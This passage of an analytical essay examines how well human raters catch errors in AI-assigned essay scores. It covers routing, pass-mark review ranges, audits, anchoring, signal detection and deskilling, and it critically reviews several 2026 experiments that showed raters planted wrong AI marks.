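| Burleigh, mathematics conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | Kappa 0.83 | Kappa 0.21 |
| Raikote and colleagues, university data mining | 35% | QWK 0.88 | QWK 0.54 |
| Raikote and colleagues, engineering, strict threshold | 45% | QWK 0.84 | QWK 0.42 |
| Raikote and colleagues, school science, second round of corrections | 43% | QWK 0.41 | QWK 0.33 |

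In every row, the AI did better on the answers that were not sent to people. In the first row, it scores about 30 of every 100 answers incorrectly. Routing sends 40 of the 100 to people, including 24 of the 30 errors, and the other 6 errors are among the 60 answers that nobody checks.

In the last row, the AI kept 43% of the answers and still scored them badly. Raikote and colleagues claim in their summary that the system scores 35% to 65% of answers with a QWK of at least 0.80 across three datasets, but their highest QWK on school science is 0.76. Their best result overall, 0.88, is based on only about 46 answers. On the engineering answers, a looser threshold let the AI keep 90% of the work, but QWK on that share fell to 0.67.

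No person scored the routed answers during any of these tests. Cong and colleagues set the answers aside, Raikote and colleagues used existing grades in place of new scores from a teacher, and Burleigh sent the answers to a larger model, which improved on Claude Haiku's scores but reached a kappa of only 0.47.

People may struggle with the same answers. Burleigh's three experts split two to one on a tenth of the decisions, and on those, even Claude Haiku's confidence was only a little better than chance at separating right decisions from wrong ones. This result may look worse than it is, because the "right" decision in those cases was only the majority view of three experts. One extra human score may therefore not settle a difficult case, and a programme may need two or three.

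Disagreement between models is another possible signal. If two models give an essay 55 and 68, at least one score must be far from the correct mark, and a person should check the essay. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the score is right. In the psychology study, all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with staff least. That comparison covers only three universities, so disagreement might still identify some wrong marks within each one, but a programme shouldn't treat a matching score from a second model as a substitute for a human score.

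### Scores near a pass mark

How serious an error is also depends on how close the candidate's score is to the pass mark. An error of four marks hardly matters to a candidate on 85, but it can decide whether a candidate on 61 passes.

Suppose the pass mark is 60 and that, at any given AI score, the AI-minus-human difference follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4 marks. A candidate with an AI score of 62 would fail under a human rater if the AI score were more than 2 marks above the human score. That is half a standard deviation, so the chance is about 31%. For a candidate with an AI score of 68, the gap would have to be more than 8 marks, or two standard deviations, and the chance drops to about 2%.

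A programme might want to keep the risk of a wrong pass or fail below 5% for every candidate whose score nobody reviews. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and the AI's scoring errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. Only 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, so people must review every AI score within about 6.6 points (1.645 × 4) of the pass mark, from 53.4 to 66.6. If AI scores are normally distributed with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 10, about 44% of candidates fall in that range.

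The 5% risk applies only at the edges of the range, and the average risk is far lower. Without review, about 11% of candidates would get a different result from the one a human rater would have given. With review, about 0.5% would, provided the reviewers give the same scores they would have given without the AI.

The width of the range depends on the assumed standard deviation of the AI's errors. In the psychology study, the standard deviation for the averaged AI marks was about 9. Using 9 instead of 4 widens the range to 14.8 marks on either side of the pass mark. The range then includes 81% of candidates, so the programme would save little by routing. If the AI's marks around the pass mark are 2 too high on average, the whole range should also move up by 2. A programme should therefore estimate the mean and standard deviation of the errors from its own essays near the pass mark, since an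 average over the whole scale can hide a bias there.

### Appeals and the random audit

Some errors will get past all of these rules, and an appeal gives the candidate a chance to correct one. The person who hears the appeal should score the work without seeing the AI score, which may pull their judgement towards it. Appeals are a poor measure of how often the AI is wrong, because candidates who think they deserved more will appeal but those who received too many marks will not. If an AI bunches its marks towards the middle, appeals would therefore reveal some of the strong work it has under-marked but almost none of the weak work it has over-marked.

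The programme can't estimate the remaining errors from the routed essays either, because it picked those for being difficult or close to the pass mark. It needs blind human scores for a random sample of the essays that its rules left to the AI. Suppose it audits 500 essays and finds that the AI was more than five marks out on 25, or 5%. The true rate is then probably between about 3% and 7%. If it audited only 100 and found the same 5%, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 2% to 11%. At least two raters should score each audited essay, because with only one, some of the apparent AI errors will be the rater's own.

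The audit has to continue as long as the AI is in use. Corsi and colleagues advise institutions to gather new local evidence whenever the underlying model changes, and they point out that a vendor can alter a model without telling anyone. After such a change, the model's accuracy could fall while its confidence stayed high, and only the audit would show the problem.

Routing may also affect the raters. Jain and colleagues note that much of the research on routing ignores how the routing system can change human performance. In the pass-mark example, reviewers would see only essays that the AI had scored between 53.4 and 66.6. They might go weeks without reading many that were clearly excellent or hopeless, and could lose their sense of how a borderline essay compares with the rest. None of the routing tests measured this, because none used live raters. A programme can reduce the risk with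 little extra work by mixing the audit essays into the same queue without labelling them, so that raters keep seeing the full range of quality.

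## Why checking a score is a different task from giving one

Reviewers probably don't give the same scores they would have given without the AI, although the pass-mark calculation assumed they do. A reviewer has to decide whether the score on the screen is wrong enough to change, which is a different task from reading an essay and settling on a score. Survey statisticians, psychologists and automation researchers have each explained why checking might produce different scores, and their explanations lead to different predictions about what goes wrong.

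### Dependent verification in survey coding

A census clerk called a coder turns a person's written answer about their occupation into a number from a list, and a second clerk, the verifier, may check it. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, calls this dependent verification if the verifier can see the first coder's number. In independent verification, the other coders work without seeing that number, and a rule such as a majority vote determines the final code. A rater who reviews AI scores is doing dependent verification, with a model as the first coder.

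Survey coding is fairly similar to marking because it also takes judgement. Lyberg reports that error rates of 10% to 20% are not uncommon for occupation and industry, and that some coders gave more than a tenth of the answers a different code the second time they saw them. Statistics Sweden, the national statistics agency, therefore had to define the right code by having several skilled people code the same answer, much as ETS defines a consensus score.

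The agency's rule of thumb was that dependent verifiers left half of the wrong codes unchanged. Some of the evidence came from a 1967 study of the 1965 census. Three especially skilled coders independently recoded a sample of forms, and an expert decided the cases where all three differed. In one subsample, verification had cut errors in coding people's relationship to the head of household from 19 to 9 (53%). For industry, which has a harder three-digit code, it had cut errors from 80 to 53 (34%).

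Lyberg warns that these figures probably understate the verifiers' performance, because a code could count as wrong even when one of the three skilled coders had chosen it. The figures also show only the net reduction in errors. A verifier who corrected 35 wrong codes and changed 8 right ones to wrong ones would also have reduced the number of errors from 80 to 53, so the verifiers may have caught more than 34% of the errors.

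Later work found much the same. In *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) report that verifiers missed at least 50% of coding errors. People who checked a list of homes did better, adding 81% of the missing homes, perhaps because a house is easier to see than a wrong code. In *An Overview of the Quality Control Program*, Harris of the US National Center for Health Statistics says that dependent verifiers agreed with up to 70% of wrong codes but almost never changed a right code to a wrong one. They were more effective on simple items such as age and sex than on medical codes. If essay scoring is similar, raters should catch a larger share of the AI's errors in scoring spelling than in scoring quality of argument.

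But people can check even simple material poorly. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three ways of entering data from 30 sheets. Checking the entries by eye left about 30 times as many errors as entering everything twice, and was not significantly better than entering the data once with no check.

The result that fits the theory least well comes from Harris and French (1980), in *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding*. They had the same death certificates checked in several ways. Dependent verifiers put the original coders' error rate at 3.67%, almost the same as the 3.75% from three coders working independently. The best estimate, from experts who coded the certificates afresh, was 4.27%. But these dependent verifiers knew that someone would review their work, whereas verifiers in earlier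 years had known that almost nobody would. Harris and French doubted that everyday coding could reproduce those conditions without losing the cost advantage of dependent verification.

Experts were also affected. Those who could see the work of two earlier coders estimated the error rate at only 3.05%, well below the estimate from experts who could not see it.

Lyberg concludes that the more accurate coders should do the coding and the less accurate ones should check it. Suppose that one group of coders makes errors on 10% of answers and another on 20%, and that verifiers from either group catch half the errors in the codes they check. When the weaker group codes and the stronger group checks, which was the usual arrangement, 10% of the final codes are wrong. Swapping the groups reduces this to 5%. Managers resisted the idea. For AI-assisted scoring, it implies that the accuracy of the AI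 score can matter more than the skill of the person who checks it. The argument depends on a catch rate that does not vary with the verifier's skill. Lyberg found the rate rather stable overall, although it clearly differed between the easy and the hard census question.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) applies an explanation from the 2012 paper to AI suggestions. The explanation is that people save mental effort, rely on shortcuts such as first impressions, let liking or trust affect their judgement, and expect a system's output to follow some logic. If so, raters should change fewer scores when each change means extra work, such as writing a justification. Their attitudes to AI and the quality of the first few AI scores they see should also affect how many later errors they correct. Beck and colleagues propose no test of the expectation of logic because they could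 not observe it directly.

### How far the AI score pulls the mark

A census verifier must keep a code or replace it, since no code lies halfway between dentist and miner. A rater can move a score part of the way. Anchoring is the pull of a number already seen on the judgement that follows, and a simple model of it treats the final score as a weighted average:

final score = w × AI score + (1 − w) × own judgement

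"Own judgement" is the score the rater would have given without seeing the AI score, and w is the weight she gives to the AI score, from 0 (she ignores it) to 1 (she accepts it unchanged). Suppose the AI score is 5 out of 10, her own judgement is 8 and w is 0.6. The final score is then 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2.

If 8 is the right score, she noticed that the AI had scored too harshly, but her revised score was still 1.8 points too low. Her change would count toward the override rate, and a study that treated any change as detection would record that she had caught the error.

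If 5 is the right score, however, the same pull has brought her closer to it, so giving the AI score some weight is not a mistake in itself. If the rater's errors and the AI's are independent and neither is biased, the most accurate weighted average gives more weight to whichever has the smaller errors. A rater whose errors have twice the standard deviation of the AI's should then give the AI score a weight of 0.8. Keeping that weight does harm when the essay plainly contradicts the AI score.

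Rearranging the formula gives w = (own judgement − final score) / (own judgement − AI score), which here is 1.8 / 3 = 0.6. In ordinary verification, a researcher must estimate the rater's own judgement, for example from other raters' blind scores on the same essay. Averages can then mislead, because if 60 out of 100 raters accept the AI's 5 and the other 40 ignore it and give 8, the mean is 6.2 although nobody gave a score near 6. Anchoring would produce many scores between 5 and 8, whereas outright acceptance by some raters would produce two separate clusters.

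Anchoring also makes raters agree more without making them more accurate. Suppose two raters would give an essay 8 and 6 if they scored it blind, and the right score is 7. If both see an AI score of 5 and give it a weight of 0.6, they will give 6.2 and 5.4. The gap between them shrinks from 2 points to 0.8, but their average falls from 7 to 5.8. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators may overstate quality when they have all seen the same suggestion. They also cite research by Rastogi and others in which anchoring increased when people had less time to decide, so a demanding hourly target could increase the weight raters give the AI score.

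### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a person can distinguish two kinds of case and how much evidence she wants before she acts. A rater checking AI scores has some degree of doubt about each one. Wrong scores raise more doubt on average, but some right scores look odd and some wrong ones look reasonable. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between the average doubt for wrong scores and the average for right scores, in standard deviations. The threshold is the amount of doubt at which she changes the score.

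Sensitivity and threshold both affect the catch rate and the false correction rate. Suppose that a rater catches 45% of wrong AI scores and changes 2% of right ones. If doubt follows a normal distribution with the same spread for right and wrong scores, her threshold is 2.05 standard deviations above the average for right scores and 0.13 above the average for wrong ones, so her sensitivity (d′) is about 1.9. If she lowers the threshold to 1.5 standard deviations above the average for right scores, she will catch 67% of the wrong scores and wrongly change 6.7% of the right ones, although her sensitivity is the same. A programme would need to look at both rates to show that training had improved her sensitivity.

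The theory also helps to explain why people miss errors more often when errors are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the effect when people searched baggage images and mammograms or looked for driving hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, so training offers only limited protection.

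When targets are rare, people usually make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections, according to *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026). This suggests that they demand more evidence before reporting a target and also give up the search sooner. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts by Wolfe and others to reduce the effect, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also produced more false alarms, which fits this account.

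Another explanation is that attention lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. If raters also miss errors mainly because their minds wander, shorter sessions or more varied work may help more than urging them to be more suspicious.

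How rare each kind of target is also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI might often give one mark too many and, once in a thousand essays, give top marks to a memorised answer on the wrong topic. Raters could become good at catching the extra mark and still miss the memorised answer, which is the far more serious error.

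These experiments may not transfer well to essays. Unlike a knife in a bag, a wrong score has no location, and people may disagree about whether it is wrong. AI error rates are also often far above 1%. Rarity could even have the opposite effect. Cox contrasts the low-prevalence effect with prevalence-induced concept change, in which people who meet fewer clear cases begin to count milder ones. Such a rater would object to smaller and smaller discrepancies as the AI improved. Feedback may influence which effect is stronger, and raters who verify AI scores seldom learn which ones were wrong.

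### Which skills could fade

All of these explanations concern a rater who can see the AI score, while skill decay concerns what happens to her over months of checking. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, distinguish two results of depending too much on automation. People may do badly when the automation is wrong, often because they have lost track of the situation. They may also forget how to do the task, or never learn it, and so do badly when the automation is taken away. For this loss of skill, Patton and colleagues cite Bainbridge's classic 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". It argues that people must step in when automation fails, but automation deprives them of the practice they need to do so.

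Patton and colleagues also give the opposing argument that, by reducing workload, an aid may free attention for learning how the task works and leave people better at it once the aid is gone. In their task, participants steered a ship on a screen and had to remember how six other ships moved in response, so an aid that highlighted the likely enemy could leave them much less to remember. Raters can reread an essay, so the benefit to them is less obvious. They could still use the time they save to study the AI's explanations, if their targets allow it.

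How much practice a rater loses depends on how she checks. If she scores the essay before looking at the AI's score, she practises nearly everything that blind scoring requires. If she looks at the AI's score first and reads until it seems acceptable, she still practises reading, spotting language errors and applying the rubric's wording. But she no longer practises choosing between neighbouring marks without a suggestion, weighing one criterion against another or remembering what a borderline essay looks like, and those skills are probably the most likely to decline. If she approves scores without reading the essays, she practises almost none of the skills that scoring requires.

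New raters may be at greater risk than experienced ones. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, argue that a trainee surgeon could become very good at verifying answers without learning to generate them. An experienced surgeon can test the AI's advice against years of cases, but a trainee may use that advice as the standard. A new examiner is in much the same position as the trainee. Their editorial is an opinion about medicine, though, and they also accept that AI can help people learn by giving feedback and pointing out what they overlooked.

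A rater could also pick up the AI's standard over a year of checking. The models in the UK psychology study bunched their marks towards the middle. A rater who had seen thousands of such marks might start to mark the same way, even when scoring blind. Her errors would then lean in the same direction as the AI's, whereas loss of practice alone would be more likely to scatter her scores on both sides of the reference score. Fresh training on reference essays might correct this fairly quickly, in which case the problem would be drift and not deskilling.

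### The arithmetic of review

Even a rater who catches many errors can leave the scores worse than she found them. Let p be the share of AI scores that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false correction rate, and assume that each catch restores the right score. Out of N scores, the number wrong after review is:

N × [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f]

The first part is the number of errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the number of right scores she changes to wrong ones. Suppose that 8% of 10,000 AI scores are wrong, the catch rate is 45% and the false correction rate is 2%. The reviewer misses 440 of the 800 wrong scores and changes 184 of the 9,200 right ones to wrong ones. That leaves 624 errors, so she has reduced the number of errors by only 22% despite catching 45% of them.

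Suppose a better model then gets only 2% of scores wrong and the reviewer behaves as before. She misses 110 of the 200 wrong scores and changes 196 of the 9,800 right ones to wrong ones. After review, 306 scores are wrong, about 50% more than the 200 there would have been without review.

Review breaks even when the number of catches equals the number of false corrections, so that pc = (1 − p)f. The break-even catch rate is therefore:

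c = f(1 − p) / p

The table applies this to 10,000 scores, with the catch rate still at 45% and the false correction rate at 2%.

| AI scores wrong before review | Errors missed | Right scores spoiled | Wrong after review | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (8%) | 440 | 184 | 624 | 23% |
| 400 (4%) | 220 | 192 | 412 | 48% |
| 200 (2%) | 110 | 196 | 306 | 98% |
| 100 (1%) | 55 | 198 | 253 | None: even catching every error would not be enough |

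This reviewer starts to do harm once the AI's error rate falls below f / (c + f), or about 4.3%.

Signal detection theory suggests that, with the same sensitivity, she should raise her threshold to about 3.0 in the 2% case to leave the fewest errors. She would then catch only about 15% of the wrong scores, but she would wrongly change so few right ones that about 185 errors would remain. A falling catch rate can therefore be a sensible response to a better AI, although in this case her checking removes only about 15 errors from 10,000 scores.

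The results depend heavily on the false correction rate. Harris found that survey verifiers almost never changed a correct code to a wrong one. If the false correction rate were 0.1% instead of 2%, about 120 errors would remain in the case that started with 200, and review would clearly help. Essay raters may make more needless changes than survey verifiers, because their scale has many neighbouring marks. Reluctance to change scores makes people miss errors but also protects correct scores, so a measure that reduces this reluctance could increase false corrections.

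Given anchoring, it is optimistic to assume that each catch restores the right score. If only 70% of the catches in the 8% case end at the right score, review leaves 732 wrong scores instead of 624.

Counting errors also ignores their size. In the 2% case, the reviewer catches 90 errors and makes 196 false corrections. If each catch removes an error of five marks and each false correction adds an error of one mark, she removes 450 marks of error and adds 196. Review then increases the number of wrong scores but reduces the total error. A programme has to decide which of the two matters more, and near a pass mark a false correction of one mark can change a candidate's result.

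### What happens when the AI score is hidden

Raters cannot defer to an AI score they cannot see, but hiding the score does not restore lost skill. A rater who misses errors because of anchoring or a high threshold for objecting should therefore score the same essays well without seeing the AI score.

Suppose a rater who has verified AI scores for a year approves 55 of 100 wrong ones. Some weeks later, when she is unlikely to remember the essays, she scores all 100 without seeing the AI scores, mixed in with other essays. If she matches the reference score on 80 of them, she could have corrected most of the errors and was deferring to the AI. If she matches it on only 50, deference explains much less, because she gets half of these essays wrong even without seeing an AI score.

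Without earlier blind results for comparison, the 50 is not proof that she has lost skill, since essays that the AI gets wrong may be hard for people too. Deference and deskilling can occur together. For example, a rater who used to match on 80 when scoring blind may now match on 65, and correct only 45 when she can see the AI score.

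## Experiments in which raters are shown a wrong AI score

When a rater accepts a wrong AI score at work, it is usually impossible to tell whether she deferred to it or could not have scored the essay correctly herself. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by assigning a wrong score to work whose correct score they already know. Two 2026 studies did this, one with schoolteachers in Greece and the other with teaching experts in Taiwan. The first team concluded that experts have only a limited capacity to oversee AI, and the second that experts can still detect unreliable AI scores. The two teams' results are more similar than these conclusions suggest.

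### The same wrong mark from an AI or a colleague

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a short online experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one exercise in her own subject, with a student's answers and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers had chosen the mark, but the survey told each teacher, at random, that it came from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

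The experiment also randomised whether the mark was too low or too high. In the harsh version, the student got four of the five parts of the answer right, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one part was right, so the fair mark was 2. A list next to the exercise labelled every part as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could find the fair mark by counting the correct parts.

The teacher then entered the mark she would give. The main measure was the gap between her mark and the fair one, in either direction, so a teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3.

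| Version | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.384 | 1.584 | 0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

The adjusted difference allows for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. Dividing 0.300 by 1.384 gives the 22% increase that Goulas and colleagues report in their summary. Without adjustment, the averages differ by 0.200, or 14%.

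If nobody went above 8, teachers gave the harsh script an average of about 6.6 when a colleague had supposedly proposed the 5, and about 6.4 when an AI had. The experiment measures how much more teachers defer to an AI than to a colleague, but not how much they defer to either, because no group marked the script without a proposed mark. It therefore can't confirm that seeing a wrong mark mattered much more than who had proposed it, even though both averages are well below 8. Some teachers might have given the harsh script a 7 without seeing the 5. In the lenient version, many might have been reluctant to give any student 2 out of 10, or might have awarded partial credit for the parts labelled incorrect.

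The label made no detectable difference in the lenient version, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the harsh version. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the two versions in a combined analysis. However, the separate estimates differ by only about 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.28 if they are treated as independent, so the difference would not be significant. The claim that teachers defer to an AI's harsh marks but not to its lenient ones therefore needs to be tested in another experiment. Under both labels, teachers also ended up further from the fair mark in the lenient version than in the harsh one, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that scepticism led them to "fully close the gap".

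The checklist is the design's main strength because raters didn't need marking skill to arrive at 8, so a lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for the extra deference to the AI. It is also the main weakness, because examiners rarely get a list of which parts of an answer are right. Goulas and colleagues accept that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make people rely on the AI more or judge more independently.

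Each teacher also marked only one script that came with a proposed mark, and that mark was always three points off. The results therefore can't show whether teachers would have become more wary after seeing several wrong marks, or how often they would have changed correct ones. Half the respondents finished the survey in 7.2 minutes or less, and no real student's grade depended on it.

### Did teachers think the AI was more competent?

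After entering a mark, teachers rated the supposed grader on its ability, intentions, fairness and responsibility, and on whether they understood its reasoning. The scale ran from −5 to +5. Goulas and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect passed through each of these beliefs. For ability, the calculation is:

effect through ability = (change in perceived ability under the AI label) × (change in the gap for each extra point of perceived ability)

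In the harsh version this was 0.218, or 73% of the total effect of 0.300. Their explanation is that teachers saw the AI as more competent than a colleague and so left its low mark unchanged.

But the paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. That would make the first term negative, so the product could be positive only if the second term were negative too. Teachers who thought more highly of the grader would then have corrected its mark more, which is the opposite of deference. The explanation therefore does not fit the ratings, unless adjusting for the teachers' characteristics reverses the difference in rated ability.

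The order of the questions is also a problem, because a teacher who has just raised a 5 to an 8 has a new reason to think the grader incompetent. A low rating could therefore be a result of correcting the mark instead of a cause. Goulas and colleagues describe the mediation analysis as suggestive.

Their findings about who deferred most also need care. In the harsh version, the label had a significant effect on teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated their own technological literacy highly, but no significant effect on older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers or those less confident with technology. The summary presents this as a warning about likely early adopters of AI. However, a significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in another do not prove that the groups differ, and the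 paper advises caution because some of the confidence intervals overlap.

As a group, teachers corrected the harsh mark less when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague, even though they distrusted the AI as a grader. At the end of the survey, their average willingness to let an AI grade was −1.03 on the same −5 to +5 scale, and they rated AI grading as slightly unethical. A programme is therefore unlikely to learn how far raters defer to an AI by asking whether they trust it.

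### Twelve experts and 26 planted errors

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used scores from a real AI and gave raters no list of right answers. The EduPanel system runs on Google's Gemini 3 Flash model and scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, visual design and how well the pace suits the intended learner. Twelve raters from Taiwanese universities, all with teaching experience, each gave 120 scores, rating 12 videos on ten qualities. The videos covered Kepler's third law, cell division, the centres of triangles and a common problem in machine learning.

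In the first round, the experts scored blind. In the second, they saw EduPanel's score and reasoning for each quality, rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5, and could then change their own score. The researchers told the experts to verify the AI's scores and not copy them, because the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention that some scores were planted errors.

The researchers had altered 34 of the 120 AI scores by at least two points. They later discarded eight of these, leaving 26 that an expert should have been able to recognize as wrong from the video alone. Of the 26, 17 were too harsh and nine were too generous.

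Dong and colleagues counted an error as caught if the expert rated their agreement with the AI score as 1 or 2. By this measure, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct AI scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Four points is the largest possible error on this scale, equivalent to giving the worst score to a video that deserves the best.

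The rates depend on the cut-off, so the researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which uses the full range of agreement ratings. It was 0.77, meaning that a randomly chosen planted error had a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct AI score 77% of the time.

These catch and false-alarm rates correspond to a signal detection sensitivity of about 1.1, compared with 1.9 for the hypothetical reviewer who caught 45% of errors. Review by these experts would have reduced the number of wrong scores only if the AI got more than about 19% of scores wrong. This assumes that every objection led to a change and that every change to a correct score made it wrong.

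This comparison may be unfair to the experts, because an AI score counted as "correct" if it was within one point of the reference. An expert who reasonably objected to a 4 that should have been a 3 would count as raising a false alarm.

In other respects, the experiment probably made errors easier to catch than they would be in routine scoring. The researchers altered more than a quarter of the AI scores, and people tend to miss targets when they are rare. The researchers also warned the experts to verify, and discarded errors that required specialist knowledge to spot.

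### Why the experts changed so few scores

The experts changed their own scores in 21% of cases where they had seen a planted error and in 17% of cases where the AI score was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise bad AI output without changing their own ratings. Keeping their ratings in such cases was often not a failure in this experiment.

Suppose an expert gives a video's pacing a 4 in the first round and then sees a planted AI score of 1. If she disagrees with the AI, she should keep her 4. In ordinary verification, by contrast, the AI's score stands unless the rater changes it, so making no change would accept the wrong 1. A low revision rate in this experiment would be a bad sign only if the experts' blind first-round scores were wrong and the AI had given them good reason to change.

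Experts moved their scores towards a planted error and away from the reference in about 11 of 312 chances, or fewer than 4%. These moves made up 17% of the changes that experts made after seeing a planted error.

Experts might have done much worse without a saved score of their own. Those in the experiment raised no objection to 56% of the planted errors, and in ordinary verification many of those errors would presumably have been accepted. The experiment could not measure how many, because every expert scored every video blind first.

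### Whether the AI made the experts more accurate

On the 86 scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's scores. Eight of the 12 improved, and none got clearly worse. Agreement among the experts rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for any number of raters.

Dong and colleagues caution that the AI may not have caused the 0.14-point improvement, because no control group rescored the videos without it. Experts may score more accurately on a second attempt because they know the videos and the rubric better.

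The reference scores also favoured the AI. One researcher set them after considering the experts' blind scores, their discussion and the AI's own comments. When the team used references calculated only from the experts' blind scores, the gain shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points. Those references have the opposite bias, because each expert's first-round score helped set the reference it was judged against. The true gain could therefore lie between the original and recalculated figures, but it cannot be attributed to the AI because the study had no control group.

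The rise in agreement does not depend on the choice of reference, but raters could agree more because they anchored on the same AI scores, without becoming any more accurate.

The best evidence that the AI sometimes helped comes from a video on meiosis, the type of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The narrator said that a cell copies its DNA during prophase I, but it does so earlier. EduPanel flagged the mistake. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one had commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. Dong and colleagues count up to 16 cases in which the AI may have detected something that most experts missed.

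Verification is weakest when the rater lacks the relevant knowledge, as the same example shows. An expert who doesn't know when a cell copies its DNA can learn from a correct AI comment, but she would struggle to reject a confident wrong one. The 44% catch rate doesn't cover such cases, because the researchers excluded planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video.

### AI suggestions in a real course

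Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, ran a randomized trial in an economics course at the University of Michigan, with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants (TAs). The TAs checked essays against about 35 rubric items. For each item, a system using OpenAI's GPT-4o highlighted relevant sentences, judged whether the student had met the requirement and drafted a comment. Some TAs received these suggestions for the first assignment, and the rest received them for the second.

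Lu and colleagues planted no errors. The assistants changed 11.3% of the AI's judgements, which the researchers take as a sign that the assistants did not accept its suggestions blindly. The changes do show that the assistants were paying some attention, but not how many errors they missed.

Another part of the study gives a rough upper limit on the share of AI errors that the assistants caught. An expert judged 2,100 rubric items in 60 of the essays, and the same AI method agreed with the expert on 84.6% of them. If the AI was also wrong on 15.4% of the items that the assistants checked, they caught at most 73% of its errors (11.3 / 15.4), and fewer if some of their changes were mistaken. One expert is a weak reference for essays on which trained assistants often disagreed.

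Assistants changed 4.7 AI judgements per first draft on the first assignment and 0.7 on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer rubrics. It cannot be due to the same assistants growing complacent, because the groups swapped between assignments, but the records don't show whether the second group also checked less carefully.

Students whose assistants had AI suggestions scored about 5 percentage points higher on their revised drafts. However, the AI method that scored those drafts had also judged the rubric items and helped to write the comments, so the higher scores may partly reflect students following its own comments. Scores did not detectably differ on a later test, which people graded without knowing which feedback each student had received. In interviews, the assistants said the suggestions saved time, but according to the system's logs they spent about as long on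 the essays with the AI as without it.

### Portfolios marked in 13 minutes

Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment*, asked six Australian assessors to mark trainee teachers' portfolios during a single workshop. The assessors took an average of 78.8 minutes without AI and about 13 minutes with it. The AI tool, which used GPT-4, pointed to passages in the portfolio, suggested scores and drafted the feedback.

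The comparison is weak because all the assessors first marked a literacy portfolio without the AI and then a mathematics portfolio with it. The mathematics portfolio may have been easier, and by then the assessors had 90 minutes of practice. The times with the AI are also approximate.

More importantly, the study had no reference scores. Assessors in this programme normally spend three to four hours on a portfolio, and the procedure asked them to form their own judgement before looking at the AI's. One assessor did all of this in about eight minutes. The assessors said they saved time on writing, not on examining evidence, but the study has no measure of accuracy to support this.

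The assessors' feedback became more complete, covering an average of 6.8 of the seven teaching standards instead of 5.3. But the AI supplied a draft organised by standard, so the increase is little evidence of how carefully anyone had read the portfolio. The AI and the assessors disagreed in 15% of the judgements compared. Ersozlu and colleagues sensibly treat such disagreements as material for discussion, but without a reference judgement nobody can tell how often the AI was wrong. They present the work as a pilot and say that its results should not be read as stable effects.

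### How help and missed errors can go together

An AI can make raters more accurate on average while causing errors they would not have made alone. Suppose a rater scoring without the AI is always one mark off, too high as often as too low. She then sees AI scores that are right on nine essays and three marks too high on a tenth, and each time she gives a score halfway between the AI's and her own.

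On the nine essays, her error falls from 1 mark to 0.5. On the tenth, her mark is one or two marks too high, depending on which way her own judgement was off, so her error averages 1.5. Across all ten essays, her average error falls from 1.0 to 0.6. A programme that looked only at this average would miss the larger error on the tenth essay, which she would have marked more accurately, on average, without seeing the AI score.

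The two experiments with planted or invented errors each measure only part of the effect of showing raters an AI score. Every proposed mark in the Greek experiment was wrong, so the experiment could show harm from deference but not any benefit from good advice. In the EduPanel study, the gain in accuracy is based only on scores that the researchers had not altered, so it excludes any harm from the planted errors.

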